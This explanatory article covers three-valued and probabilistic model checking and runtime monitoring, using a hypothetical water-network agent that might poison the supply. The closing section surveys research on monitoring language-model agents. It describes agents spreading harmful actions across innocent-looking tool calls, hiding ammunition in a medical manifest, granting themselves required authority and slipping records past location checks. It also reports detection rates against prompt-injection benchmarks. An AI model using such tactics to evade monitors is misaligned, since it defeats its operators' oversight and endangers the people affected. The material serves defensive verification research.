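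A formula of *temporal logic* states the property. It combines atoms, such as c for "a catastrophe has occurred", with "and", "or", "not" and operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) describes single paths, and a graph satisfies an LTL formula if all its paths do. Computation tree logic (CTL) can also state that something holds on every path or on some path from a given state. To check "on every path, always not c", a program searches the graph from the start and stops if it finds a state labeled c. The search visits each state at most once, even if there are infinitely many paths.

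The main limitation is memory. A network of 40 valves, each open or closed, has 2⁴⁰ states, which is more than a trillion. Engineers therefore merge states that differ only in details they consider irrelevant. Grumberg's *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* gives the example of a traffic light that is red, green or yellow. A smaller model merges green and yellow into "go". The real light always returns to red, but the smaller model has a path that stays at "go" forever, so a checker wrongly reports that the light may never return to red. Merging can also make labels unknown. If a valve is open in some of the merged states and closed in others, "the valve is open" is neither true nor false of the merged state.

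Bruns and Godefroid's *partial Kripke structures* (1999) allow for this with a third label. Such a structure has a set of states S, a set of arrows R and a labeling

$$L : S \times P \to \{\text{true},\, ?,\, \text{false}\}$$

where P is the set of atoms. Kleene's strong tables give the value of compound formulas, with "in every next state" as a minimum over the next states and "in some next state" as a maximum.

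Unknown labels also arise when a search runs out of time. Bruns and Godefroid represent everything unexplored by one extra state in which every atom is ?. Each unexplored arrow leads to this state, and its only outgoing arrow leads back to itself. A definite answer about this partial graph also holds for the full system. But "no catastrophe ever" cannot evaluate to true while an arrow leads from a reachable state to the unexplored one, so a partial search can refute this property but not confirm it. A probabilistic threshold is easier to meet, because the chance of entering the unexplored state only adds to u, the probability of an unknown verdict.

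Researchers still use three-valued models to make large problems manageable. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) applies them to a logic for multi-agent systems whose formulas can refer to the agents' strategies. In a scheduling example, merging states made it possible to verify cases too large for current tools, though merging also leaves some formulas undefined.

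### Two runs of an ordinary checker

Bruns and Godefroid proved in *Generalized Model Checking* (2000) that a three-step procedure lets an existing two-valued checker handle a partial graph without modification.

1. Put the formula in *positive form*. Push each "not" inward until it stands directly before an atom, so that "not (p and q)" becomes "(not p) or (not q)", and "not always p" becomes "eventually not p". Then replace each remaining "not p" with a new atom p̄. Its label is the opposite of p's, and it is ? wherever p is ?.
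2. Change every ? to false, including the labels of the new atoms, and run the checker. If it returns true, the answer is true.
3. Otherwise, change every ? to true and run the checker again. If it returns false, the answer is false. If it returns true, the answer is ?.

This works because a formula in positive form contains no "not", so changing a label from false to true can make the formula true but never false. If the formula is true with every ? set to false, it stays true whatever the unknown labels turn out to be, and if it is false with every ? set to true, it stays false.

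The water network can be modeled as a graph with a start state and one state for each kind of history. The property "on every path, always not c" is rewritten as "on every path, always c̄", where c̄ stands for "not c". The label of c̄ is true at the start and after an ordinary repair, false after the poisoning, and ? after either outage. When the checker reads ? as false, it finds states where c̄ is false and returns false. When it reads ? as true, c̄ is still false after the poisoning, so it returns false again. Both runs return false, so the answer is false. If the agent could not poison the supply, only the second run would return true, and the answer would be ?.

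Relabeling takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so the procedure has the same complexity as ordinary checking. For CTL, Bruns and Godefroid also merge the two runs into one search that takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the number of states and arrows.

### When "optimistic" means the opposite

Bruns and Godefroid call a labeling *optimistic* if it turns ? into true and *pessimistic* if it turns ? into false. These names fit atoms that describe something good. If the atom is "catastrophe", their optimistic labeling counts every unknown state as a catastrophe, which is the pessimistic completion as defined earlier.

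| Formula in positive form | Effect of reading ? as true | Effect of reading ? as false |
|---|---|---|
| On some path, eventually c | Unknown states count as catastrophes | Unknown states count as safe |
| On every path, always c̄ | Unknown states count as safe | Unknown states count as catastrophes |

The two formulas are negations of each other, so an evaluator may use either one to test the same agent. A report of "the optimistic result" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the formula.

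Skipping the positive form is a more serious mistake. Suppose the agent can cause either outage but cannot poison the supply, and an evaluator checks "always not c" directly. With ? read as false, no state has the label c, so the checker returns true and the procedure stops, certifying that no catastrophe ever happens when the correct answer is ?.

### The thorough semantics

The two-run method, like Kleene's tables, can leave a formula undecided even when its value is certain. Bruns and Godefroid's example is the formula "q and (p or not p)" in a state where q is true and p is ?. Kleene's tables give ?, although the formula is true whether p is true or false. In the two-run method, "not p" becomes p̄. The first run makes p and p̄ both false, and the second makes them both true. Neither is possible in reality, since p̄ stands for the negation of p, but the formula comes out false in the first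 run and true in the second.

Bruns and Godefroid therefore define a second semantics, which they call *thorough*. A completion of a partial graph M replaces every ? with true or false. The thorough value of a formula φ is

$$[M \models \varphi]_t = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every completion of } M \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if no completion of } M \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ ? & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

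This is supervaluation with every completion of the graph counted as admissible.

The thorough semantics can also settle formulas that are not logical truths but that Kleene's tables leave unknown. In *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, Godefroid and Piterman consider a program that sets x to 1 and y to 0, then replaces x with 2f(x) and y with f(y), and then restores the original values. The function f is unknown, except that it returns an integer. The property is that y is odd at some point, and that x is odd whenever y is. Only the middle step can make y odd, but x is even there, so the property is false for every f. Kleene's tables give ?, because the parity of y is unknown in the middle step. A conventional tool would try to settle the question by analyzing the code of f, which takes a lot of computation and may never finish.

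### One state, different answers on different visits

A completion can give a state's unknown label a different value each time a path passes through the state. Bruns and Godefroid allow a completion to contain several copies of one state, provided that the copies agree with its definite labels and their arrows match the original ones. For example, suppose an agent returns each week to a pumping station with a broken pressure gauge, and the graph represents the station as one state where "the pressure is low" is ?. The formula "the pressure is low this week and not low next week" would be false if the station had to keep one label. In the thorough semantics it is ?, because a completion can use one copy of the station for this week and another for next week.

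Godefroid and Piterman compare a completion to a strategy in a game, because it can assign each label according to the path so far. This suits judges of histories, since their verdicts can depend on everything that happened before. Two histories may reach the same state of the graph by different routes, and the missing fact may differ between them.

But a state's label cannot depend on what happens later. In another of their examples, p is ? in the first state, and the next step leads either to a state where p stays true forever or to one where it stays false forever. The formula says that p has the same value in the first two states. Each path satisfies the formula under some label for the first state, but no single label works for both paths, so no completion satisfies it.

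That is the right result if p is a fact about the first day, such as the pressure in a pipe, which cannot depend on the next day's events. It is too strict if the missing item is a verdict on the whole history, because two histories with the same beginning can deserve different verdicts. Godefroid and Piterman also study a weaker definition, which completes each path separately and so fits verdicts on whole histories better.

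### What the thorough check costs

*Generalized model checking* is the problem of deciding whether at least one completion satisfies a formula. Computing the thorough value takes at most two such decisions, one for the formula and one for its negation. If the graph has no unknown labels, the problem is ordinary model checking. If the graph has a single state in which everything is unknown, every Kripke structure is a completion of it, so the problem becomes *satisfiability*, which is deciding whether the formula can be true at all. Generalized model checking is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability.

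Godefroid, in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, lists the costs as the formula grows:

| Logic | Ordinary or two-run check | Generalized model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic ("and", "or", "not") | Linear time | NP-complete |
| Modal logic (adds "in every next state") | Linear time | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
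| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no known fast algorithm, but none has been ruled out. A 2EXPTIME-complete problem needs doubly exponential time, which grows like $2^{2^n}$. This is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6.

The entry for LTL corrects Bruns and Godefroid's 2000 claim that the problem was EXPTIME-complete and that the running time grew with the square of the graph's size. Their construction used a nondeterministic automaton, a machine that reads a path and may guess how it will continue. Different branches of the graph may require different guesses, but the automaton has to guess before it reaches them, so it can miss a completion that satisfies the formula. Godefroid and Piterman replace it with a deterministic automaton,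 which does not guess but may have doubly exponentially many states.

Deciding whether some completion of the model satisfies a formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The proof starts from a 2EXPTIME-hard problem, which is to decide whether any program can choose its outputs so that a formula holds for every sequence of inputs. This problem can be encoded as a graph whose inputs are known and whose outputs are labeled ?. Each completion of the graph assigns outputs to every sequence of inputs, so a completion that satisfies the formula describes a program that solves the original problem. If each path can be completed separately, the problem is easier but still EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it can require exponential memory.

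These worst cases matter less for certifying safety than for classifying failures. An evaluator can establish that an LTL property is true under every completion by building one graph with all the possible labels and running an ordinary check on it. The doubly exponential problem arises only if this check fails and the evaluator wants to know whether the property is false under every completion or only under some.

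Formulas are also usually short, while graphs are large. For a fixed LTL formula, generalized model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the graph, with a degree that depends on the formula. For *safety properties*, where every violation can be detected from a finite prefix, Godefroid and Piterman show that the time is linear in the size of the graph. "No catastrophe ever" is a safety property if later events cannot undo a catastrophe.

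### When the costly check gains nothing

For many common properties, the thorough semantics gives the same answers as two ordinary runs. This holds when each atom has a single *polarity*, meaning that if the formula is rewritten so that "not" appears only directly before atoms, each atom appears either always with "not" or always without it. Godefroid credits *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking* (Godefroid and Huth, 2005) with showing that every such formula is *self-minimizing*, meaning that the two semantics agree on it.

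For partial Kripke structures, this follows from the two-run method. The runs can give a misleading ? only by labeling p and p̄ in impossible combinations. If the formula contains just one of the two, each run checks a genuine completion. An answer of ? then means that one completion violates the formula and another satisfies it, so the thorough value is ? too.

In "no catastrophe ever", the atom c appears only negated, so one of the two runs checks the completion in which every unknown state is a catastrophe, and the other checks the completion in which every unknown state is safe. An evaluator who gets ? from these runs can skip a thorough check, because it would also return ?.

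The answer can change if the formula spells out what a catastrophe is. Take the earlier history in which the agent cuts off both districts at once, and let H stand for "the hospital is in the north". The catastrophe condition is

$$(N \;\text{and}\; H) \;\text{or}\; (S \;\text{and not}\; H)$$

where N and S mean that the north and south are cut off. Here H has mixed polarity, and the thorough semantics gives true where Kleene's tables give ?. If the designers use separate atoms for "the hospital is in the north" and "the hospital is in the south", each atom has a single polarity and the thorough value is ? again. One completion then makes both atoms false and leaves the city without a hospital. The thorough semantics respects a link between unknowns only if the formula expresses it.

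Fixed facts must also stay the same over time. If the agent cuts off the north in one week and the south in the next, a completion can keep the hospital out of both outages by placing it in the south during the first week and in the north during the second. To exclude this, the evaluator can check whether any completion satisfies both "no catastrophe ever" and "H is always true on every path or always false on every path". No completion does, so a catastrophe is certain. If only one fixed fact is missing, it is easier to run an ordinary checker once for each location of the hospital. With k independent fixed facts missing, this takes up to 2ᵏ runs.

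*Thorough Checking Revisited*, by Nejati, Gheorghiu and Chechik, combines three-valued checking with thorough checking, which takes more computation. Its algorithm first runs a three-valued check and stops if the answer is definite. Otherwise, it tests whether the formula is self-minimizing and, if so, returns "maybe". It rewrites only the remaining formulas, putting each into an equivalent form on which another three-valued check gives the thorough answer. In the paper's example, y must always be odd, and x must be odd until y is not odd. These requirements contradict each other, but the first check returns "maybe" for each and therefore for their conjunction. After rewriting, the check returns false. The algorithm delays rewriting but cannot always avoid it, and rewriting can make a formula exponentially longer.

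### Markov chains with question marks

A plain state graph shows what can happen but not how often. Any agent that could poison the supply violates "no catastrophe ever", even if it does so only once in a billion runs. To test a policy against a risk threshold, evaluators need a *Markov chain*, which is a state graph with a probability on each arrow. The probabilities on the arrows out of each state add up to 1.

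Arora and Rao allow a Markov chain to have unknown labels but require exact probabilities. A path can then satisfy a property ψ, violate it, or have the value ?. The three-way verdict for the formula "ψ holds with probability at least θ" is almost the same as for a policy with risk threshold ε = 1 − θ. The formula is true if the satisfying paths have total probability at least θ, false if the violating paths have total probability at least 1 − θ, and ? otherwise.

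Arora and Rao's algorithm follows the two-run method. It replaces negated atoms, treats ? as false and runs PRISM, an ordinary probabilistic checker, without modification. If the formula fails, the algorithm treats ? as true and runs PRISM again.

For the water network, ψ is "no catastrophe ever" and θ is 0.95, since the risk threshold is 0.05. Under policy A, the start state leads to an ordinary repair with probability 0.93, to the poisoning with probability 0.01 and to each of the two outages with probability 0.03. The first run counts both outages as catastrophes and gives ψ a probability of 0.93, which is below θ. The second counts them as safe and gives 0.99, which is above θ, so the answer is "?". The two probabilities are 1 minus the endpoints of policy A's risk interval.

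The chain is more useful when the agent works for several weeks. To model this, we add arrows from the repair and the two outages back to the start, and end the run if the agent poisons the supply. The table shows the probability of avoiding a catastrophe for a given number of weeks.

| Weeks | Unknown outages count as catastrophes | Unknown outages count as safe | Verdict at θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
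| 1 | 0.930 | 0.990 | ? |
| 5 | 0.696 | 0.951 | ? |
| 6 | 0.647 | 0.941 | False |

Over six weeks, the poisonings alone exceed the threshold, so the missing street map no longer matters. There are 1,093 possible six-week histories, but the checker only has to update the probabilities of five states six times.

In Arora and Rao's examples, more unknown labels widen the range of thresholds for which the answer is unknown (?). Arora and Rao test whether an atom q holds in the next state, for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. In one chain, the answer is true up to 0.2, ? from 0.3 to 0.7 and false from 0.8. In a chain with the same states but more unknown labels, it is true up to 0.2 and ? from 0.3 to 0.9.

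Their rules for true and false both apply when ψ holds with probability exactly θ and no path is unknown, which is the overlap mentioned earlier. The algorithm returns true here because it tests for true first. The algorithm and the rules can also give different results when some paths are unknown. Suppose a policy poisons the supply with probability 0.05 and has an unknown outcome with probability 0.02. The printed rules make the formula false. But when the algorithm counts ? as true, ψ holds with probability 0.95, which exactly meets the threshold, so the algorithm returns ?. That is the better answer, since the policy meets the threshold if its unknown outcomes are safe. The strict inequality in the earlier three-way verdict removes both problems.

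### When the probabilities are uncertain too

Merging states in a Markov chain can blur the probabilities as well as the labels. Suppose a policy behaves differently on weekdays and at weekends, and a smaller model merges the two start states:

| | Ordinary repair | Outage (unknown) | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 0.97 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Weekend | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Merged | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.025 to 0.06 | 0.005 to 0.02 |

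Fecher, Leucker and Wolf, and later Katoen and others, combined such interval probabilities with three-valued answers. A property is true if it holds for every choice of probabilities within the intervals, false if it fails for every choice, and ? otherwise. Arora and Rao explain that ? in this work means the model has lost too much information and its users should merge fewer states. In Arora and Rao's own chains, the missing information is about the system itself.

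*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a quick way to find the worst case for probability intervals without trying every combination. The method gives each next state its lowest probability, then assigns what is left to the worst state until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on. In the merged model, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.95, which leaves 0.05. Poisoning gets 0.015 and the outage gets 0.035. If the outage counts as a catastrophe, the risk is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. In the best case, the repair gets the whole 0.05 and the outage counts as safe, so the risk is 0.005.

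With a risk threshold of 0.05, the answer is "?", and the evaluator can narrow the range in two ways. If new evidence shows that the outage is safe, the risk is at most 0.02 and the policy passes. Splitting the merged state shows that the policy passes on weekdays, when its risk is at most 0.03 even if the outage is a catastrophe, but it leaves the outage's label unknown.

A *Markov decision process* is a Markov chain in which the agent's actions affect the probabilities. In a *robust* Markov decision process, these probabilities are known only to lie in some set. Researchers treat the problem as a game in which an opponent, called nature, picks the probabilities that are worst for the agent. Unknown labels fit this framework if we replace each state labeled ? with one that leads to a catastrophe with some probability between 0 and 1, and to safety otherwise. The worst probability for the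 agent is 1, which gives the pessimistic completion, and the best is 0, which gives the optimistic one.

Suilen and colleagues distinguish two versions of the game. Under *static* uncertainty, nature must make the same choice each time the agent returns to a state and repeats an action. Under *dynamic* uncertainty, nature may make a new choice each time. Unknown labels can likewise be fixed or differ between visits. The two versions give the same worst-case value if both players use fixed rules that depend only on the current state and if nature's options for one state and action do not depend on its choices for another.

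The hospital example violates this last condition. Suppose a policy cuts off the north with probability 0.04 in the first week and the south with probability 0.04 in the second, and is otherwise harmless. The hospital stays in one place, so only one of these outages can harm it, and the two-week risk is 0.04. If a checker allows the hospital's location to differ between weeks, both outages are catastrophic in the worst case, and the computed risk rises to 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784. That checker cannot certify the policy at a threshold of 0.05, even though the policy is safe at that threshold.

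Links between states can make the calculation much harder. For policies rated by discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less, Suilen and colleagues report that finding a policy's worst-case value takes polynomial time if nature's choices in different states are independent and its options form a convex set. The problem is NP-hard if states can be linked arbitrarily. The hospital is an easy case because it has only two possible locations, and an evaluator can check a given policy against each one separately. Researchers call a model with a short list of possible worlds a *multi-environment* Markov decision process.

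## Verdicts on histories that have not ended

A model checker covers every run a policy can produce, but it needs a model of the agent and its environment. Once the agent is deployed, its operators may have only the prefix of a single run, which grows with every step. In *runtime verification*, a program called a *monitor* reads this prefix and reports whether the run satisfies a given property. The answer may be unknown because it depends on future steps, a kind of uncertainty that does not arise when the history is complete.

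### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define a three-valued semantics for this situation, called LTL₃. It uses the formulas of linear-time temporal logic, which describe infinite runs, but evaluates them on a finite prefix u:

$$[u \models \varphi]_3 = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if no infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ ? & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

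A prefix with the value true is a *good prefix* for φ, and one with the value false is a *bad prefix*. Any extension of a good prefix is also good, and likewise for bad prefixes. A verdict of true or false is therefore final, and the monitor can stop.

This is supervaluation with possible futures in place of completions, so truth tables fail here too. For example, "The valve is open at some time or shut at some time" is true before the run begins, although each half is unknown. Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL₃ cannot be defined by building a formula's value from the values of its parts.

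Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, show that this holds only for truth values. They give each formula two sets, the runs and prefixes that settle it as true and those that settle it as false. The set that settles an "or" as true is the union of the corresponding sets for its halves, plus every prefix whose infinite continuations all lie in that union. In the valve example, the union contains every infinite run, so the empty prefix is included and the formula is true from the start. They checked their proofs by computer. They also treat ? as the absence of a truth value, much like Kleene's "undefined".

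For the property "no catastrophe ever", any prefix that contains a catastrophe is bad, assuming that nothing later can undo it. No prefix is good, because LTL₃ counts every sequence of future events as possible, including one with a catastrophe at the next step. A monitor can therefore refute the property but never confirm it. This is a safety property. Its counterpart is a *co-safety* property, such as "the agent warns the hospital at some point", where every run that satisfies the property has a good prefix.

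Operators who know more about the system can sometimes confirm what LTL₃ cannot. If they have permanently disconnected the agent from the pumps, they can exclude the futures in which it poisons the supply. Excluding futures works like excluding completions, and wrongly excluding one is just as dangerous.

Some properties, such as "whenever the agent shuts the main valve, it later reopens it", can be neither confirmed nor refuted by a finite prefix. After any prefix, the agent may reopen the valve and leave it open forever, or it may shut the valve and never touch it again. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *ugly* if no finite continuation of it is good or bad, and they call a property *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes. Every prefix is ugly for the valve rule. An inconclusive prefix is not always ugly. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) gives the example "p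 until q". A prefix in which only p has held is inconclusive, but the next step may settle the verdict.

Rules that no monitor can settle are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of software specifications, and 43 of the monitors had a single state that always returned the inconclusive verdict "?". Designers can often fix such a rule by adding a deadline. If the agent must reopen the valve within seven days, a monitor can report a violation as soon as seven days pass without the agent reopening it.

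Even when a property is monitorable, operators may learn nothing from a monitor that never reaches a verdict. Suppose the water pressure must stay normal or low until an inspector signs off, or else stay normal forever. The monitor returns true if the inspector signs off before a pipe bursts, and false if a pipe bursts first. If neither happens, the monitor returns ? at every step, even though permanently normal pressure satisfies the rule and permanently low pressure violates it. For a safety property, an endless series of ? would mean that the run satisfies it. This example adapts one that Bauer and colleagues use to show that some monitorable properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties.

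### A monitor for the water agent

Consider a rule with two parts. The agent must never poison the supply, and it must not cut off a district before it has warned the hospital. If the agent takes one action per step, a monitor with three states is enough:

| State | Output | Next state after a repair | After a warning | After a cut-off | After a poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | ? | Not warned | Warned | Violated | Violated |
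| Warned | ? | Warned | Warned | Warned | Violated |
| Violated | False | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here is its output on a run of five steps, along with the value of each part of the rule:

| Step | Action | "Never poison" | "No cut-off before a warning" | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | Warn the hospital | ? | True | ? |
| 3 | Cut off the north | ? | True | ? |
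| 4 | Repair | ? | True | ? |
| 5 | Poison the supply | False | True | False |

The warning settles the second part for good. The whole rule stays unknown because the first part can never become true.

Bauer and colleagues show how to construct a monitor for any formula. The construction uses one automaton for the runs that satisfy the formula and another for the runs that violate it. After each step, the monitor checks which of the two could still accept some continuation. It returns ? if both could, and the corresponding definite verdict if only one could. The monitor therefore reaches a definite verdict at the earliest possible step. In the worst case, its number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for the 54 formulas with useful monitors, it was in the same range as the formula's length.

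### Presumably true and presumably false

A monitor that always returns ? is little help to an operator whose main valve is shut. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), by the same three researchers, splits ? into "presumably true" and "presumably false". Its monitor runs two others side by side. One computes the LTL₃ value, and the other evaluates the formula as if the run ended at the current step. Under the second evaluation, "eventually" requires the event to have happened already, while "always" requires only that the condition has held so far. The combined monitor reports the LTL₃ value if it is definite, and otherwise uses the second evaluation to choose between "presumably true" and "presumably false".

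For the valve rule, the monitor outputs "presumably false" while the valve is shut and "presumably true" while it is open, so the operator can now see when the agent has left something unfinished. The monitor makes no forecast, however, so "presumably" doesn't mean "probably". The property "no catastrophe ever" is presumably true until the moment of the catastrophe, however recklessly the agent behaves. Anyone who counts "presumably true" as a pass is assuming that nothing relevant will happen later.

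Bauer and colleagues want a monitor to be *impartial*, so that it never gives a definite verdict that some continuation could overturn. They also want *anticipation*, which means giving a definite verdict as soon as every continuation would lead to the same one. No two-valued semantics can be impartial, since it must assign true or false to every prefix. LTL₃ and the four-valued semantics meet both requirements, but the presumptive values in the four-valued semantics can change back and forth as the run continues.

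A log that stops with the valve shut can be interpreted in two ways, and each component monitor matches one of them. If only the recording stopped, the LTL₃ value is correct. If the interaction itself ended, the other monitor's verdict is correct, and the agent has broken the rule.

### An open future and an undecided judge

A prefix can be inconclusive because its future is open. Its completions are the possible futures, and waiting can settle the verdict. A finished history can also be unknown, because the judge has no verdict for it. The completions are then ways of assigning verdicts, and settling the unknown requires evidence, such as a street map, or a decision about what counts as a catastrophe.

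Both kinds arise if the water agent works for several weeks. Each week it makes repairs, cuts off one district or poisons the supply. If it has cut off both districts at some point, the hospital has lost its water for a week, and the judge returns "catastrophe".

| What has happened so far | Verdict if the run ends here | Verdict if it may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Only repairs | Safe | ? |
| North cut off, south never | ? | ? |
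| South cut off, north never | ? | ? |
| Supply poisoned, or both districts cut off | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

In the first row, only the future is missing. In the second, the verdict also depends on where the hospital is, which a street map would show. If the hospital is in the north, the catastrophe has already happened. If it is in the south, the run has been harmless so far and only its future is open. Without a map, waiting settles the verdict only if the agent goes on to cut off the south or poison the supply. If the agent only makes repairs, the verdict is still unknown when the history ends.

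To account for both the unfinished history and the partial predicate, an evaluator has to consider every possible continuation w with every admissible completion C of the predicate. The prefix u is certain to end in catastrophe if C(uw) is "catastrophe" for every pair, and certain to be safe if it is "safe" for every pair. In all other cases the verdict is unknown.

Evaluators often stop a run after a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, and treat the run as complete. Later steps then cannot change the verdict, so "no catastrophe within 100 steps" can be confirmed at step 100. But an agent that shuts the main valve at the last step will pass, because the resulting shortage falls outside the history.

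A horizon does nothing for the judge's own unknowns, and moving it further away can increase them. Under policy A, 6% of one-week histories are unknown. Over two independent weeks, a history is unknown if one week has an outage and the other only repairs, or if both weeks have outages in the same district. The probability is

$$2(0.93 \times 0.06) + 2(0.03)^2 = 0.1134$$

or about 11%. The longer history also turns some unknowns into catastrophes, since the agent cuts off a different district each week with probability 0.0018.

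Unseen facts can also cause a monitor to reach a wrong verdict during a run. A conventional trace lists the facts that hold at each step, so a fact that no sensor reported counts as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) instead uses one atom for "observed to be true" and another for "observed to be false". In one of its examples, a conventional monitor wrongly classified one property as true and another as false. The new monitor returned a different inconclusive verdict for each, and the system should react differently to the two verdicts.

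### Automata with "don't care" words

If a run can last any number of weeks, nobody can list the judge's verdict on every history. But the four rows of the table above are enough, because the current row and the next action determine the next row. Such a description is a *three-valued deterministic finite automaton*. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) defines it as an automaton whose states are each accepting, rejecting or "don't care". The automaton reads a finished history, called a *word*, and the state it ends in gives the verdict. The name "don't care" is misleading for a catastrophe judge, because the evaluators care about these histories but have no verdict on them.

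A *separating automaton* has only accepting and rejecting states, and agrees with the three-valued automaton on every word that the latter accepts or rejects. It is therefore a *regular* completion of the judge, meaning one that a finite automaton can compute. If "accepting" means safe, relabeling every "don't care" state as accepting gives the optimistic completion, and relabeling them all as rejecting gives the pessimistic one. So a judge of this kind always has a computable completion, unlike the judge built from Kleene's two inseparable sets. If such a judge leaves infinitely many histories unknown, it also has completions that no finite automaton can compute.

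*Learning Minimal Separating DFA's for Compositional Verification* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2009) gives an algorithm that learns a smallest separating automaton by asking queries. The number of queries is quadratic in the product of the sizes of the smallest automata for the accepted and rejected words. The main application is verifying a large system in parts, where a small automaton describes what one part may assume about the rest. The whole task can still be hard even when the number of queries is small. *Greybox Learning of Languages Recognizable by Event-Recording Automata* (2024) notes that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a three-valued one generalizes a problem known to be computationally hard.

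*DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) builds a three-valued automaton in linear time from labeled samples in alphabetical order. Evaluators could use the same method to turn labeled logs into a partial judge.

The smallest completion is not always the right one. As *On Minimization and Learning of Deterministic ω-Automata* (2022) explains, an ordinary automaton on finite words has a unique smallest equivalent, which a program can find efficiently by merging states. With "don't care" words, there may be several smallest automata. The water judge has exactly three completions with two states, one state for safe runs and one for catastrophes. In all three, poisoning leads to the catastrophe state. Because cutting off both districts is a catastrophe, north outages, south outages, or both must lead there too. The first option places the hospital in the north, the second places it in the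 south, and the third is the pessimistic completion. The optimistic completion needs four states, because it must record which district the agent has cut off. A program that looks only for the smallest automaton may therefore place the hospital in the north without any evidence.

### Monitors for language-model agents

Recent monitors for language-model agents mostly use rules about the past, such as "no payment without an earlier approval", so their verdicts don't depend on what happens later. A monitor that has the evidence can check such a rule as soon as the agent proposes a payment.

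*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, edits the cargo manifest so that its free text mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft. Each tool call looks acceptable alone, but together they break the rule that an aircraft with this marking may carry only medical cargo. The paper uses three monitors, one each for locations, the order and timing of events, and the meaning of text. Each monitor returns "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" or "violated", and the system adopts the worst of the three verdicts.

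The four values come from Bauer and colleagues, but here "presumably" means that a verdict rests on a heuristic, in this case a list of keywords. Kekatos and colleagues can reuse the values this way because none of their rules concerns the future. They note that a rule such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility" would depend on events that have not happened yet. Each verdict would then need two parts, one for its truth status and one for the confidence behind it.

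They also specify that any test of an object's location returns false if the object has no location. This is optimistic for the test "the record is outside its permitted area", but it would be pessimistic for "the record is in an approved store". As with unknown labels in model checking, whether reading a gap as false is optimistic or pessimistic depends on the formula.

Before the agent's tool call takes effect, a *shield* tries it on a copy of the simulated world. Under the default policy, the shield blocks definite violations and refers presumptive ones to a human operator. Under the precautionary policy it blocks both. Kekatos and colleagues tested the system on nine attacks and nine harmless runs in the evacuation setting:

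| Monitoring | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 |
| Any one monitor | 7 of 9 |
| Best pair of monitors | 3 of 9 |
| All three, default policy | 1 of 9 |
| All three, precautionary policy | 0 of 9 |

The two policies differed on one attack, which involved a record that only the keyword test had identified as confidential. Neither policy refused a harmless run, so blocking this attack did not add any false refusals in this test. Nine attacks are too few to establish a low failure rate, because the 95% interval for zero successful attacks in nine reaches 29.9%. In a larger set of 400 randomized scenarios, the full system missed no attacks, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at 1.8%. However, Kekatos and colleagues designed both sets of attacks around their own rules.

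The researchers also ran 400 episodes with a scripted planner that did not know the rules. The shield reduced the share of episodes in which the planner broke the rules from 77% to zero. It also reduced the share in which the planner delivered the patient's record from 100% to 85%, because in the rest the planner could reach no facility that the rules allowed. The choice of blocking policy made no difference, since no presumptive verdicts arose. Separate tests found that some tools could place a record in a forbidden location without triggering the location check, and that the agent could grant itself the authority that a rule required. The researchers then fixed these defects.

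Many existing records lack the evidence that such rules need. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through an existing monitor, MonPoly. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks that spread the harm over several innocent-looking tool calls. Five rules that required earlier approval for risky actions, such as deleting data or making a payment, flagged the final harmful step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks. On GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

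The rules raise false alarms because an AgentDojo run contains only one user message, sent before the agent proposes any action, so the user can never approve one. The rules therefore fire on every action of a risky type, including those the user asked for. On the benchmark's banking runs, the researchers classed rules tied to a specific approval or a time limit as "unevaluable", because none of the 1,545 runs recorded an approval or a timestamp. They propose twelve fields for every logged event, including a time, an approval identifier and the state before and after the action. Extra fields would not help if users still had no chance to respond. In τ-bench, a benchmark with longer conversations, 52.5% of runs include permission before the agent changes anything, compared with 0.6% in STAC.

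A monitor can prevent harm only if it gives its verdict in time. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired only at that call. For STAC, the figures were 11.8% and 61.5%.

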